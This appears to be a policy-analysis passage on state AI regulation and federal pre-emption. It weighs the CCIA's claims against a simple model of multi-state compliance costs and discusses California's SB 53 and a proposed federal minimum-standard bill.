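Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues that inconsistent laws hit small businesses hardest and may lead some services to leave a state. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about \$600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that \$561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, under the group's assumptions. The estimate doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance.

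The number of laws matters less than how much work each new one adds. If complying with the first state's law costs $C$, and a company has to redo a share $d$ of the work for every further state, complying in $n$ states costs

$$C \times \bigl(1 + (n-1)\,d\bigr).$$

Say the first state costs \$5 million.

| Share of work redone | Three states | Fifty states |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | \$6 million | \$29.5 million |
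| 50% | \$10 million | \$127.5 million |
| 100% | \$15 million | \$250 million |

The share is probably low for the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, because New York and Illinois borrowed from California and a developer can reuse most of its safety framework. The main addition is Illinois's audits. These laws also spare small companies nearly all the work. Schruers has a better case about laws that apply to ordinary businesses, especially when those laws conflict. His example was states that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data the websites would need to do it.

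SB 53 limits duplication in two ways. It overrides city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own. A federal reporting law could therefore replace much of California's without a dispute over pre-emption.

Pre-emption became harder in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Her new version would make federal law a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in place. Developers would still have to follow the strictest state law in each area, which is much of what they complain about now. Somebody would also have to decide which law is stricter. A 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, but it is less obvious whether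 a confidential audit every six months protects people better than a yearly one that the company must publish.
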